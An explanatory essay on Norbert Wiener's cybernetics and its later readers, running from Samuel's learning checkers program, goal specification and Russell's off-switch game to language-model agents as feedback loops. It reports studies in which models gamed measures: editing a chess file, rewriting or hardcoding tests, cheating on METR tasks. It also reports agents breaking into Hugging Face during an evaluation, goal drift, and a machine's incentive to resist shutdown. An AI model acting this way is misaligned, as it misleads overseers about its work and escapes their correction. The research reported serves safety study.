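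Wiener discussed the review in *The Human Use of Human Beings*. He thought Dubarle's machine was much too crude to take control by itself, and that the greater danger was that a person or a small group would use it to increase their control over everyone else. He also thought leaders might govern without any such machine, by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had designed them. In the 1950 edition, which Pinker quotes, Wiener warned of a "threatening new Fascism dependent on the machine à gouverner".

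Wiener thought people were protected because a machine could not yet allow for the great range of things they might do. It could dominate only a society whose members hardly differed from one another. Read with his chapter on ants, this suggests a greater danger. A government that finds its people hard to predict can try to build a better machine, but it can also make the people more alike by giving them fixed jobs and punishing unusual opinions. Doing so would improve the machine's forecasts even if the machine stayed the same.

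Citizens can also change their behaviour once they discover how the state predicts it, just as a pilot turns right after noticing that the shells always burst on the left. So a forecast of average behaviour could predict the demand for bread well but a rebellion badly.

Distance would hinder such a government less than it hindered earlier ones. Wiener described an architect in Europe who supervises a building in the United States by sending plans and receiving photographs every day. He concluded that people's power extends as far as they can perceive events and send instructions.

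Pinker objects that Wiener's two main themes conflict. He argues that a society with the free discussion and working institutions Wiener defended can adapt them to keep technology under control. He attributes differences in freedom of thought almost entirely to laws, institutions and customs. Governments jailed and executed Enlightenment thinkers when people wrote with quills. Today the most technologically advanced countries score highest on democracy and human rights, and they have not put cameras in every bar and bedroom, though they have long been able to.

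The historical comparison is good evidence that technology alone does not produce tyranny, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference to an existing tyranny. Free countries may be technologically advanced because freedom helps science and trade, in which case their good scores are little evidence of what a dictator could do with the same equipment. A better test would compare similar repressive governments with and without the technology. Pinker replies in part that influential dissidents were easy to find even without modern technology, because they had to spread their views through networks of people who knew them.

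Wiener and Pinker also disagree less than it first appears. Both thought that the danger came from what people do with machines, and that open institutions were the best protection. Wiener, writing when teachers had to swear loyalty oaths, did not share Pinker's confidence that democratic institutions will hold.

### How later readers have judged the book

The physicist Seth Lloyd (2019), in *Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever*, called the book "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong". Its automation forecast fits both descriptions, since Wiener foresaw computers that would run factories and do clerical work but misjudged how many people they would put out of work. Lloyd also values the book's reminder that a democracy endangers itself when it fights totalitarianism with totalitarian weapons. Wiener made that argument most forcefully in the closing pages of the 1950 edition, which readers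 of the second edition largely missed.

Bynum regards Wiener as the founder of information ethics, the study of the moral questions that arise when people store, send and process information. He compares Wiener with Aristotle. Both described people as beings who take in information, reason about it and adjust what they do, and on Bynum's reading both thought that a good human life consists in doing this well. He finds four principles of justice in the chapter on law:

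- People should be free to develop their abilities fully.
- What is just for A and B should remain just if they change places.
- Goodwill between people should have no limits short of humanity itself.
- The state should not restrict freedom more than the existence of the community requires.

Wiener gave a historical case in which such principles failed. When European settlers made land treaties with Native Americans, the settlers had more people and better weapons, so the two sides did not bargain freely. The Native Americans had no concept of private land ownership and, in Wiener's account, meant to share hunting rights, but the settlers, on the most favourable interpretation of their conduct, thought they were buying the land outright. Clearer treaties would have removed this misunderstanding but not the coercion, so Wiener wanted the law to be both unambiguous and free of duress.

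Bynum presents these principles as following from Wiener's view of human nature, but Wiener was more cautious. He doubted that anyone could justify a conception of justice by an authority higher than a moral code, and offered his own as what he and the people around him considered necessary. He took the first three principles from the French Revolution's liberty, equality and fraternity. Bynum admits that many passages are "disappointingly sketchy", and his account is probably more systematic than the book.

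The questions Wiener asked are a stronger reason to consider him a founder of the field. He looked for the effects of information technology on work, security and democracy before they became obvious, and he suggested ways to deal with them. He also worked on devices to help people, including a glove that would let deaf people feel speech as vibrations on the skin. Bynum finds similar methods in later work. In the 1970s, Walter Maner taught a course on ethical problems that computers create or make worse. In 1985, James Moor argued that computers let people do things that nobody has yet made rules for.

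Heims, who otherwise admires the book, complains that it neglects subjective experience. In his view, Wiener treated sensations and feelings only as information that helps an organism survive. The chapter on learning supports Heims's criticism, because Wiener suggested there that emotion might control an essential stage of learning but didn't discuss what it is like to be afraid or in pain. He also wrote that people are patterns, not the matter that makes them up, and that sending a person by telegraph was therefore impossible only for technical reasons. He considered how someone could keep an organism alive while taking it apart and rebuilding it elsewhere, but not what the traveller would experience.

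This omission weakens his account of inhuman use. Wiener objected to repetitive work mainly because it uses so little of a person's brain. Someone who has done such work might complain first that it was boring or humiliating. An employer could also make full use of a talented engineer's abilities while keeping her frightened and exhausted. Wiener would have condemned this, and his principles of liberty and goodwill would give him grounds to, but wasted capacity and blocked messages alone would not easily explain what was wrong.

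Heims thinks the omission also had practical consequences. Many people learned the technical part of cybernetics without Wiener's social philosophy, and some of them used it for purposes he hated. The mathematics of feedback does not rule out such uses, since the same equations describe a controller that helps people and one that exploits them.

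## Learning machines and the purpose put into them

A learning machine changes its own rule of action based on its results. Wiener expected such machines to be more capable than ordinary controllers. He also expected them to be more dangerous, because someone who knows a machine's original rule may not know what it will do after a month of practice.

### Feedback that changes the rule

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener described learning as feedback of a higher order, and one of his examples was a telephone exchange. Most people repeatedly call the same few numbers, yet an ordinary automatic exchange connects every call by the same process, however often the number is called. The Philips company in the Netherlands built equipment that recorded past calls and gave better service to the frequent ones. This counts as learning, rather than the ordinary control involved in connecting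 one call, because the exchange uses the record of many calls to change how it connects later ones.

Wiener imagined an anti-aircraft gun that worked on the same two levels. A fast loop would aim the gun using a rule for predicting the aircraft's path. A slower process would identify patterns in how that particular aircraft flew and rewrite the rule. As far as he knew, nobody had built one.

In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener considered any system that turns incoming messages into outgoing ones according to some principle. Such a system learns if it adjusts that principle to perform better by some criterion. Without a criterion, it cannot learn. Wiener illustrated this with the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, which nobody can learn to win because the hoops walk about the field and the Queen keeps changing the rules, so nothing counts as winning.

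Under this definition, a system that gets steadily better at the wrong thing is still learning, because the criterion does not have to be a good one.

### Samuel's checkers program

Wiener's main example was a checkers (draughts) program written by Arthur Samuel of IBM. As Wiener described it, the program gave every legal move a figure of merit and played the move with the highest figure. The figure combined factors such as how many squares the player commanded, how freely the pieces could move and how many pieces were left, each multiplied by a weight.

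Wiener mentioned 10:3:2 and 9:4:4 as possible weights for command, mobility and number of pieces. Suppose the program has to choose between two moves with these invented scores:

| Move | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Merit with weights 9:4:4 | Merit with weights 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 25 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 29 | 22 |

The program plays B with the first set of weights and A with the second, on the same board. The same trick will work every time against a machine that never changes its weights. Between games, Samuel's program reviewed past play and searched for weights that would have favoured the positions found in won games. It then played with the new weights, so an opponent's old tricks might stop working.

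Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, reported that checkers programs of this kind could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He later added that Samuel was no expert, and that with some more instruction and practice Samuel could beat the program again. The program played clumsily at the end of a game, when the board was nearly empty, because it kept using weights suited to the middle of the game.

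Chess was harder, but Wiener's chess-playing friends expected machines to reach master level within 10 to 25 years and people to lose interest in the game. The chess computer Belle earned a master's rating in 1983, as they had predicted, but people still play chess.

Wiener's account simplifies how Samuel's checkers program learned. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain that the program adjusted its weights so that the value it gave a position would match the value it calculated by looking several moves ahead. A program could achieve a perfect match by giving every position the same value, but it would be useless at checkers. Samuel tried to prevent this by giving a large, fixed weight to having more pieces than the opponent. Sutton and Barto point out that the program could still, in principle, set its other weights to cancel the fixed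 one.

### Wiener's warning

Between 1954 and 1964, Wiener worked out a warning about such machines. Its steps are scattered over two books and an article, but they fit together as follows:

1. A learning machine may find means that its maker did not foresee.
2. It chooses among those means by the goal that people gave it, exactly as they stated it.
3. It may act too fast, or too irreversibly, for people to correct it.
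4. So people have to get the goal right before they start the machine.

Samuel's program is good evidence for the first step. Wiener argued that Samuel would have had no trouble beating the program if he had foreseen all its new habits. In the 1960 article, Wiener accepted that people may eventually understand any machine they build. But they might need years to do so, and the machine could finish its work long before then.

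For the second step he relied on stories about magic. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. His son then dies in factory machinery, and the company sends the father £200 as a consolation. The father had not said that he wanted his son to live. Wiener observed that magic of this kind grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and expected the same of automatic machines.

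Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. Nobody had experienced a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, and Wiener thought humanity would probably be gone before anyone had collected enough experience to train a machine. People would therefore have to train it on a war game. If the game's rules did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country. Wiener added that the rules of war games had always lagged behind real war.

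Wiener's view of learning machines changed. In 1954, he divided game-playing machines into two types. The Monkey's Paw type cannot learn and is completely literal-minded. He named the other type after the djinnee, the angry spirit that a fisherman lets out of a bottle in the *Arabian Nights*. This type learns, and nothing obliges it to make decisions that people would have made or would accept. By 1964, he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. Both descriptions can be true of a machine that keeps strictly to its goal but is free to find new means. Such a machine could do more damage than the Monkey's Paw type, which can do harm only through the methods its designers gave it.

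A designer can limit the means a machine uses to reach its goal. Wiener called these limits *constraints* if they are built in so that learning cannot alter them, and *preferences* if learning can. He warned that if the rules of chess are only preferences, a learning machine may turn without notice into a machine for doing something else. Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues reported something similar in *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025). When they told language models to beat a strong chess program, some edited the file that recorded the position to give themselves a winning one. The models had learned the rules of chess, but nothing in the computer prevented them from changing the file.

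Constraints help only against dangers the designer has thought of. Wiener made the same point about "failsafe" devices. An engineer who knows that a pump may break down can design it to empty itself instead of bursting under pressure, but she can't design for a danger that nobody has recognized.

### Whether people can intervene in time

To stop a machine, people need information as well as a switch. Wiener compared an operator without that information to a patient with ataxia who cannot feel where his legs are. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production can stop the machines at any time, but he may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped them six months earlier. If the factory makes 10,000 surplus bottles a day, he will have about 1.8 million by then.

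In this case the owner's information was slow. In others the machine is fast, and Wiener thought that trouble was likely whenever two controllers worked together on very different time scales. Engineers now distinguish three arrangements, in terms that are later than Wiener:

- With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each action before the machine takes it.
- With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
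- With a *human out of the loop*, nobody does either.

Suppose a program takes 20 actions a second and its supervisor needs 10 seconds to notice a fault and stop it. If she is on the loop, the program will take 200 more actions before it stops. If she is in the loop and spends 5 seconds on each approval, no faulty action goes through without her consent, but those 200 actions take nearly 17 minutes instead of 10 seconds. An employer who bought the program for its speed has a strong reason to take her out of the loop.

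Wiener wanted a person on the loop for fast, untried machines. He said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over when he saw a tree ahead. For machine translation he proposed something closer to a human in the loop, in which an expert translator would teach the machine by criticizing its work.

A person in the loop may not exercise any judgement. Wiener thought that some people handed decisions to machines to escape responsibility for them, much as a firing squad uses some blank cartridges so that each soldier can believe he did not fire a fatal shot. A supervisor who approves whatever appears on her screen is formally in the loop, but her approvals carry no information, so the machine is in effect unsupervised.

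Wiener wrote that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", but he was discussing machines that people cannot effectively interfere with after starting them. When people can interfere, they can often correct a badly stated goal, as a driver corrects a swerve. The warning is therefore as much a reason to keep machines slow enough to supervise as to state their goals carefully.

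Wiener doubted that people would state goals well. They usually go part of the way towards a goal, look at the result and think again, so they seldom have to say in advance everything they want. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He knew of a prominent engineer who had bought an expensive player-piano out of fascination with the mechanism, with no particular interest in the music. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that the danger of machines getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness".

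Even careful people find it hard to turn a purpose into a test. Wiener suggested checking a translation from English into Danish by having a second, independent machine translate it back, then comparing the result with the original. He said that passing this test was necessary but not sufficient for a good translation. The machines' independence matters because if they learned together with a matching text as their only goal, they could get a perfect score by leaving the English unchanged.

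### Samuel's refutation

Samuel published a refutation of Wiener's article in *Science* in September 1960. In the abridged passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or subsidiary ones that the machine derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

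This is a fair answer to part of the 1960 article. Wiener had taken up the novelist Samuel Butler's fear that machines would come to dominate people. He compared an intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who controls a less intelligent Roman master. A slave has his own wishes, which conflict with his master's, but Wiener gave little reason to think a machine would have wishes of its own.

Wiener's warning applies even to machines without a will. The bottle factory in his example ruins its owner by following the owner's instructions. It needs a goal only in the weak sense in which a homing torpedo has one.

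Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also the source of the danger. A program given the goal of making as many bottles as possible might infer that it should postpone all maintenance. The programmer supplied the goal and the rules of inference, so in one sense he put this decision into the machine, but he may never have considered it and might have been horrified if he had. Similarly, whoever wrote the rules of chess determined which games are possible without knowing what those games would be. Samuel was right about where the machine's behaviour comes from, but Wiener was asking whether anyone could foresee it, and Samuel's own program supported Wiener's position on that question.

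Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about blame. Wiener had written that someone who throws his responsibility on a machine will find it coming back to him, and Samuel also traced everything a machine did to people.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981) then wrote comments on one of Wiener's papers from the early 1950s for P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works. He accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and called his fears "largely unjustified". He preferred the paper he was reviewing, in which Wiener had said that the dangers of machines came from human stupidity and not from any independent will. But choosing a goal badly is a form of human stupidity, so Samuel was endorsing a view very close to the warning he rejected.

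By 1981, computers had spread widely without causing a catastrophe. This was a reasonable argument against alarm, but it was weaker evidence about learning machines, because most computers of the time followed procedures that someone had written out in full. Few had to find their own means to a goal.

### Russell's proposal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, quotes Wiener's 1960 warning in *Human Compatible* (2019) and draws a more radical conclusion from it. He thinks people will never state their goals completely, so they should stop building machines that pursue a fixed goal. His example is King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat.

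Russell also answers Samuel's point about the will. A robot told to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off. If the robot can work this out, it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. In Samuel's terms, staying switched on would be a subsidiary intention.

Russell proposes a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences instead of pursuing a fixed goal. It begins uncertain about what those preferences are and learns about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to let people stop it, because someone reaching for the off switch is evidence that it was about to do something that person does not want.

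Russell worked out the reasoning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Some invented figures for Wiener's bottle factory show how it works. The machine is considering another large batch. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the owner would want the batch, which would then be worth 40 to him, and a 30 per cent chance that he would not, in which case he would lose 60. If the machine goes ahead without asking, the expected value to the owner is

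0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10.

If it asks first and the owner always answers correctly, he approves the good batch and stops the bad one, so the expected value is

0.7 × 40 = 28.

A machine that wants only what is best for the owner will therefore ask. Now suppose that he gives the wrong answer a fraction q of the time. The value of asking falls to

28(1 − q) − 18q = 28 − 46q,

which is still better than 10 as long as he is wrong less than about 39 per cent of the time.

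The machine is supposed to learn, but learning can weaken its reason to ask. If it becomes 95 per cent sure that the owner wants the batch, going ahead is worth 35 and asking is worth 38 − 41q. It should then ask only if the owner is wrong less than about 7 per cent of the time. If it becomes completely sure, it gains nothing by asking even an owner who is never wrong.

This would be acceptable if the machine became sure only of true things. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey shows that a machine of this kind may ignore an order to shut down if its designers gave it a mistaken model of what people want. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the mathematical setting in which the machine learns a person's goals by watching and working with that person. So the designers have to get the model right beforehand, which is a version of the problem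 Russell set out to avoid.

Russell's approach still has an advantage, because designers can make a starting model broad enough to allow for many possible preferences, which is probably easier than writing down one complete and correct goal. Speed also limits the approach, because a machine that takes 20 actions a second cannot ask about each one and needs some way to decide which to ask about.

### Machines that exploit the measure

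Machines now exploit the measures people use to judge them. Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that pass a test, and later use other tests to measure what the models can do. A model can sometimes pass without doing the task the test was supposed to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming.

An exploit is often hard to tell from an honest mistake. Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini solved this problem in *ImpossibleBench* (2025) by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks from existing collections and altered the tests to contradict the tasks' written descriptions, so any program that passed must have violated the description. For example, if the description asked for a function that adds two numbers, an altered test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5.

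OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, passed 76 per cent of the tasks in one such set, where the researchers had changed a single expected result in the tests. To pass, some models edited the tests, some wrote code that recognized the tested inputs and returned the required answers, and others changed what it meant for two values to be equal.

In another set of tasks, where the tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54 per cent. When the researchers let it stop and refer a task to a person, this fell to 9 per cent. So the model often reported the problem when it had an easy way to do so. The result also suggests that some of the original cheating came from an ambiguous assignment. A programmer whose employer gives her a description and a failing test, and expects a finished program, might also assume the test is what counts.

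METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, met the same problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR did not consider these figures robust, and it regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. The figures therefore do not show that the model can do 270 hours of skilled work, but they do show how badly a measure can mislead someone who looks only at the score. Even the lower figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any it missed would still count as success. Someone has to check the result in another way, as with a faulty thermometer.

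Neither study was designed to test Wiener's warning, but they support his first premise fairly well. The researchers expected some cheating, but they neither told the models to redefine equality nor told them how to cheat on METR's tasks.

The second premise needs some revision. The father in "The Monkey's Paw" gets what he asked for, word for word, but the models in *ImpossibleBench* violated the written task description to pass the tests that measured their success. Their training may explain this if it rewarded them for passing tests, but the experiment compared finished models and could not establish the cause. If that explanation is correct, the purpose put into a machine includes everything its developers rewarded during training, and a user cannot correct it just by wording a request more carefully.

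These results provide much less evidence about the third premise, because the researchers could inspect the models' work afterwards and no one was relying on the programs. GPT-5's readiness to refer tasks to a person is encouraging, but programming tasks can wait for an answer. Tests can also have consequences outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation of their hacking skills, and METR's investigators concluded that the agents did so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

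## Language-model agents as feedback systems

A large language model is a program trained on a huge quantity of text to predict what comes next. If someone asks it a question and uses the answer, the model gets no measurement of the outcome, which makes this open-loop control in Wiener's terms. A language-model agent closes the loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model uses to choose its next action.

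### How artificial intelligence left cybernetics

Artificial intelligence became a separate field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. John McCarthy, who named the field, later wrote in a book review that he chose the name partly to escape association with cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to follow Wiener or argue with him. Many researchers in the new field wrote programs that manipulated symbols, for example to prove theorems. A theorem-proving program can finish a proof before anyone acts on it, so it needs a sensor less than a ship or a gun does.

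Control engineering and artificial intelligence never separated completely. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes them as closely intertwined in the 1960s. One of its examples is the Stanford Cart, which began as a test of whether people could steer a lunar vehicle from Earth. Over two decades, graduate students turned it into a vehicle that used a television camera to find its own way round obstacles. Another example is reinforcement learning, which grew partly out of control engineering and in which a program changes its behaviour in response to rewards.

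Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on people's judgements of their answers. Nosrati and colleagues describe this training as a control loop in which the model is the system under control, the judgements are the feedback signal and the learning procedure is the controller. That loop runs during training. An agent also runs a second loop as it works, which may repeat thousands of times. Over that many steps, the agent can drift from its goal or repeat the same mistake, and control engineers already had terms for such failures.

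### One turn of the loop

Suppose a shop's program should charge £3 to post a parcel of up to 2 kg and £5 to post a heavier one. Someone typed "less than 2" instead of "2 or less", so the program charges £5 for a parcel of exactly 2 kg. The shop has tests for parcels of 1, 2 and 3 kg, and the 2 kg test fails. The owner asks an agent to repair the program.

The *context* is the text that the model receives. At first it contains the agent's standing instructions and the owner's request. One turn of the loop then goes as follows:

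1. The model takes in the context and produces an action, such as an instruction to replace one line of the program.
2. Ordinary software around the model, called a harness, makes the change and runs the tests.
3. The harness adds the action and the result to the context. The result might be that the 2 kg test expected 3 and got 5.
4. The model takes in the longer context and produces the next action.

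Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write this as

c(t+1) = f(c(t), a(t), o(t)),

where c is the context, a is the action, o is the observation that comes back, and f is the rule for updating the context. The model selects a(t) at random, with probabilities that depend on c(t). In their account, the context is the state, the model's way of choosing actions is the regulator, and the observation is the feedback signal.

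For programming, Wang and colleagues also treat the program itself as the thing under control. The program is distinct from the context, which is only a record of it. If an employee changes the postage file while the agent is working, the context is out of date until the agent opens the file again.

The reference is the owner's postage rule. The tests are a gauge of whether the program follows that rule, and they can be wrong or incomplete. For example, all three tests could still pass if the program charged £3 for a 2.5 kg parcel.

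A loop of this kind can also be open in practice, when feedback reaches the model but has no effect on its next action. For example, the agent runs the tests, the failure appears in the context, and the model produces the same faulty edit again. Wang and colleagues call this feedback blindness.

### A cybernetics for agents

Wang and colleagues took their title from Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* and cite him directly, so the cybernetic reading of agents is their own. They say Wiener's book identified the central challenge of the machine age as making components work together reliably under uncertainty, which is a narrow summary of a book mostly about society. Their engineering programme, which treats the language model as an unreliable component, is closer to that of Qian Xuesen, whose *Engineering Cybernetics* (1954) dealt with building reliable systems from unreliable parts.

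They start from six ideas in classical cybernetics, which they call laws, and draw a design principle from each.

| Classical law | What it holds | Principle for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A system that responds to its results can correct for disturbances | Make each action depend on the last result |
| Requisite variety | A regulator needs enough different responses to match its disturbances | Give the agent enough actions, and enough internal detail to choose among them |
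| Homeostasis | A system survives by keeping certain variables within limits | Keep restoring the original goal, and revise it only if correction keeps failing |
| The black box | People can learn to control a system from its inputs and outputs alone | Treat documentation as a guess and test it with cheap, harmless actions |
| Second-order cybernetics | Observers belong to the systems they study | Monitor the agent's own reasoning as well as its surroundings |
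| Channel capacity | A regulator cannot correct more than its information channel can carry | Remove uninformative text from the context |

The homeostasis principle uses Ashby's two-loop arrangement. In the fast loop, the harness would put the original request back into the context every 20 to 50 steps, with a list of what is finished and what is still broken. If the same requirement stayed broken through several checks, the slow loop would take over and either reformulate the goal or ask a person. In the postage example, the agent might find that two of the owner's tests contradict each other, which restating the request would not resolve.

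The six principles serve three aims. *Reliability* means the agent does its job without unauthorized access, cascading failures or irreversible harm, and fails safely when it cannot. *Lifelong running* means it can work for very long periods and use what it has learned without letting old material obscure the present task. *Self-improvement* means it gets better at unfamiliar tasks by trial and error, without a person's help. Wang and colleagues argue that the aims have to come in this order. An agent that changes its working methods needs a record of past results to judge whether a change helped, and it needs to be reliable enough to survive a change that did not help.

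*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* is a position paper and reports no experiments. It lists ways in which agents fail at programming, using computers and doing research, but does not measure how often these failures occur. It also gives no data to support the interval of 20 to 50 steps. Wang and colleagues describe monitoring an agent's recent actions for repetition as the most valuable and least demanding improvement available, but they did not try it.

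They claim, fairly, that their recommendations are specific enough to be proved wrong. One is that after a failed test, the harness should reject any edit until the agent has written a diagnosis. A software team could test that rule by applying it to half of its tasks and comparing the results. But the laws do not establish in advance that the rule would work. Shannon's theorem about noisy channels, for example, does not show which parts of a context a programmer should delete.

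Wang and colleagues also address the objection that larger models will make such designs unnecessary. They argue that a larger model improves the choice of each action, while cybernetics concerns how the system around the model is arranged.

### Requisite variety in numbers

Ashby's law of requisite variety is the most mathematical of the six. Suppose a dial has 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15, and should stay at 0, but a disturbance may leave it at any of them. The regulator has four responses, which turn the dial back by 0, 4, 8 or 12 places. If the dial is at 14, turning it back 12 places leaves it at 2. The best response always brings the dial to 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the regulator cannot reduce these four outcomes to one.

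No cleverer rule would help. There are 16 disturbances and only four responses, so at least one response has to deal with four or more disturbances. Provided that no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, those four disturbances lead to four different outcomes. Wang and colleagues state the law in logarithms, as

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Here that is log₂ 16 − log₂ 4 = 4 − 2 = 2 bits, which again means four outcomes. Holding the dial at 0 every time would require 16 responses.

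Wang and colleagues leave out the important condition about different outcomes. If the dial had a reset button that returned it to 0 from anywhere, one response would be enough for all 16 disturbances. Similarly, a programmer can undo thousands of different bad edits with a single command that restores the last saved version, so a good way to undo mistakes may help an agent more than a dozen extra tools. Restoring a saved version cannot take back an email, though, or repair the fault that was there to begin with.

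The law is most useful when an agent has no suitable response. If the postage program fails because the computer lacks a required software package, an agent that can only edit text cannot make the tests pass by correcting the postage rule. It needs another kind of action, such as installing the package or asking the owner to install it.

The variety of a language model is much harder to measure. One could count the texts it might produce. Models build text from *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ texts of 100 tokens, or about 1,561 bits of variety. But nearly all of these texts are nonsense, and many of the rest are different ways of writing the same repair.

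One could instead count only the differences that the tests detect. Three tests that each pass or fail have eight possible patterns of results, or 3 bits. Both counts are correct, but a figure for variety means little until someone specifies which differences matter. Wang and colleagues also require the agent to have enough *internal* variety, the number of situations it can distinguish, but they offer no way to count it.

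A more practical measure would be how much an agent's response changes when the error changes. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, although they were studying revision, not Ashby's law. They gave models fixed drafts and asked them to add or remove an exact number of words. For one model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, the median change in length was zero for every tested request between removing 10 words and adding 20. The model can produce texts of many lengths, but its typical response to different errors in this range was the same.

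### Whether agents keep to their goals

Researchers noticed early that an agent's context could create a harmful feedback loop. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described *in-context reward hacking*, in which a model optimizes a measure more and more aggressively as it works, without further training. When one of their agents revised its earlier social media posts to attract more engagement, it succeeded, but the posts also became more toxic.

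Later experiments tested whether agents keep pursuing the goal in their instructions. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. At every step the agent received new share prices, along with news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but did not order it to change its goal.

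The researchers scored *goal drift* by comparing each run with an undisturbed one. If an agent put 80 per cent of its available money into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its drift was 0.2. They tested four models, with 20 runs in each condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, drift after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

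The agents had more trouble in another version, where they had instructions to pursue profit temporarily and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 steps, though it was slightly slow to sell its old shares in the hardest conditions. Across the models, failing to sell the old shares was a bigger problem than buying the wrong new ones.

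Having the original goal far back in a long context did not explain the drift well on its own. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a message of the same length that repeated a single token, drift was mostly much lower. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's earlier replies with a meaningless sentence. Drift increased with the number of meaningless replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and the researchers called the evidence only suggestive.

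If Arike and colleagues are right to explain the result by pattern-matching, the context can produce positive feedback. An action that departs from the goal stays in the context as an example and makes another departure more likely. This cybernetic interpretation came later and is not part of their explanation.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. This supports the objection that Wang and colleagues tried to answer, because better models largely removed the problem without changes to the system around them.

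But many of the newer models drifted when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already gone wrong. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal over the next 10 steps. The versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

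This is good evidence that an agent's history affects what it does next, even when the written goal is the same. It is weaker evidence about how often agents drift in ordinary work, because each condition had 10 runs and all the models in this test inherited the same faulty run. The effect also varied a good deal when Menon and colleagues moved the experiment to a simulated emergency room.

A programming agent may come under pressure from the material it is working on. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports tests in which three models had instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy. The agents readily abandoned instructions that opposed those values but resisted pressure to abandon the values. They broke their instructions more often as the context grew, particularly under pressure. An agent could therefore pass a check on its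 first few actions and still break its instructions later.

### Whether agents correct their mistakes

An agent that keeps its goal still has to notice and repair errors. When it has no tests to run, the model has to check its own answer. In control terms, the model is then both the sensor and the regulator, so a misunderstanding that caused an error can also hide it.

In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) explicitly designed self-correction as a cybernetic loop. To estimate the error, their system produces five solutions and measures how much they disagree, has the model rate its confidence in each step, and has it check whether each step follows from the one before. The system then prompts the model for a particular kind of repair, such as redoing a calculation. If a revision increases the estimated error, the system returns to the previous version.

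Wu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 440 reasoning tasks.

| Method | Correct answers | Overshoot | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58.4% | – | – |
| Asking the model to reconsider | 61.2% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Taking the most common of five answers | 67.5% | – | – |
| *CyberCorrect* | 79.8% | 8.2% | 3.6% |

"Overshoot" here is the share of tasks in which the estimated error rose noticeably after a revision. "Oscillation" is the share in which the model changed its answer and then changed it back. Simply asking the model to reconsider helped less than taking a majority vote, which uses no feedback.

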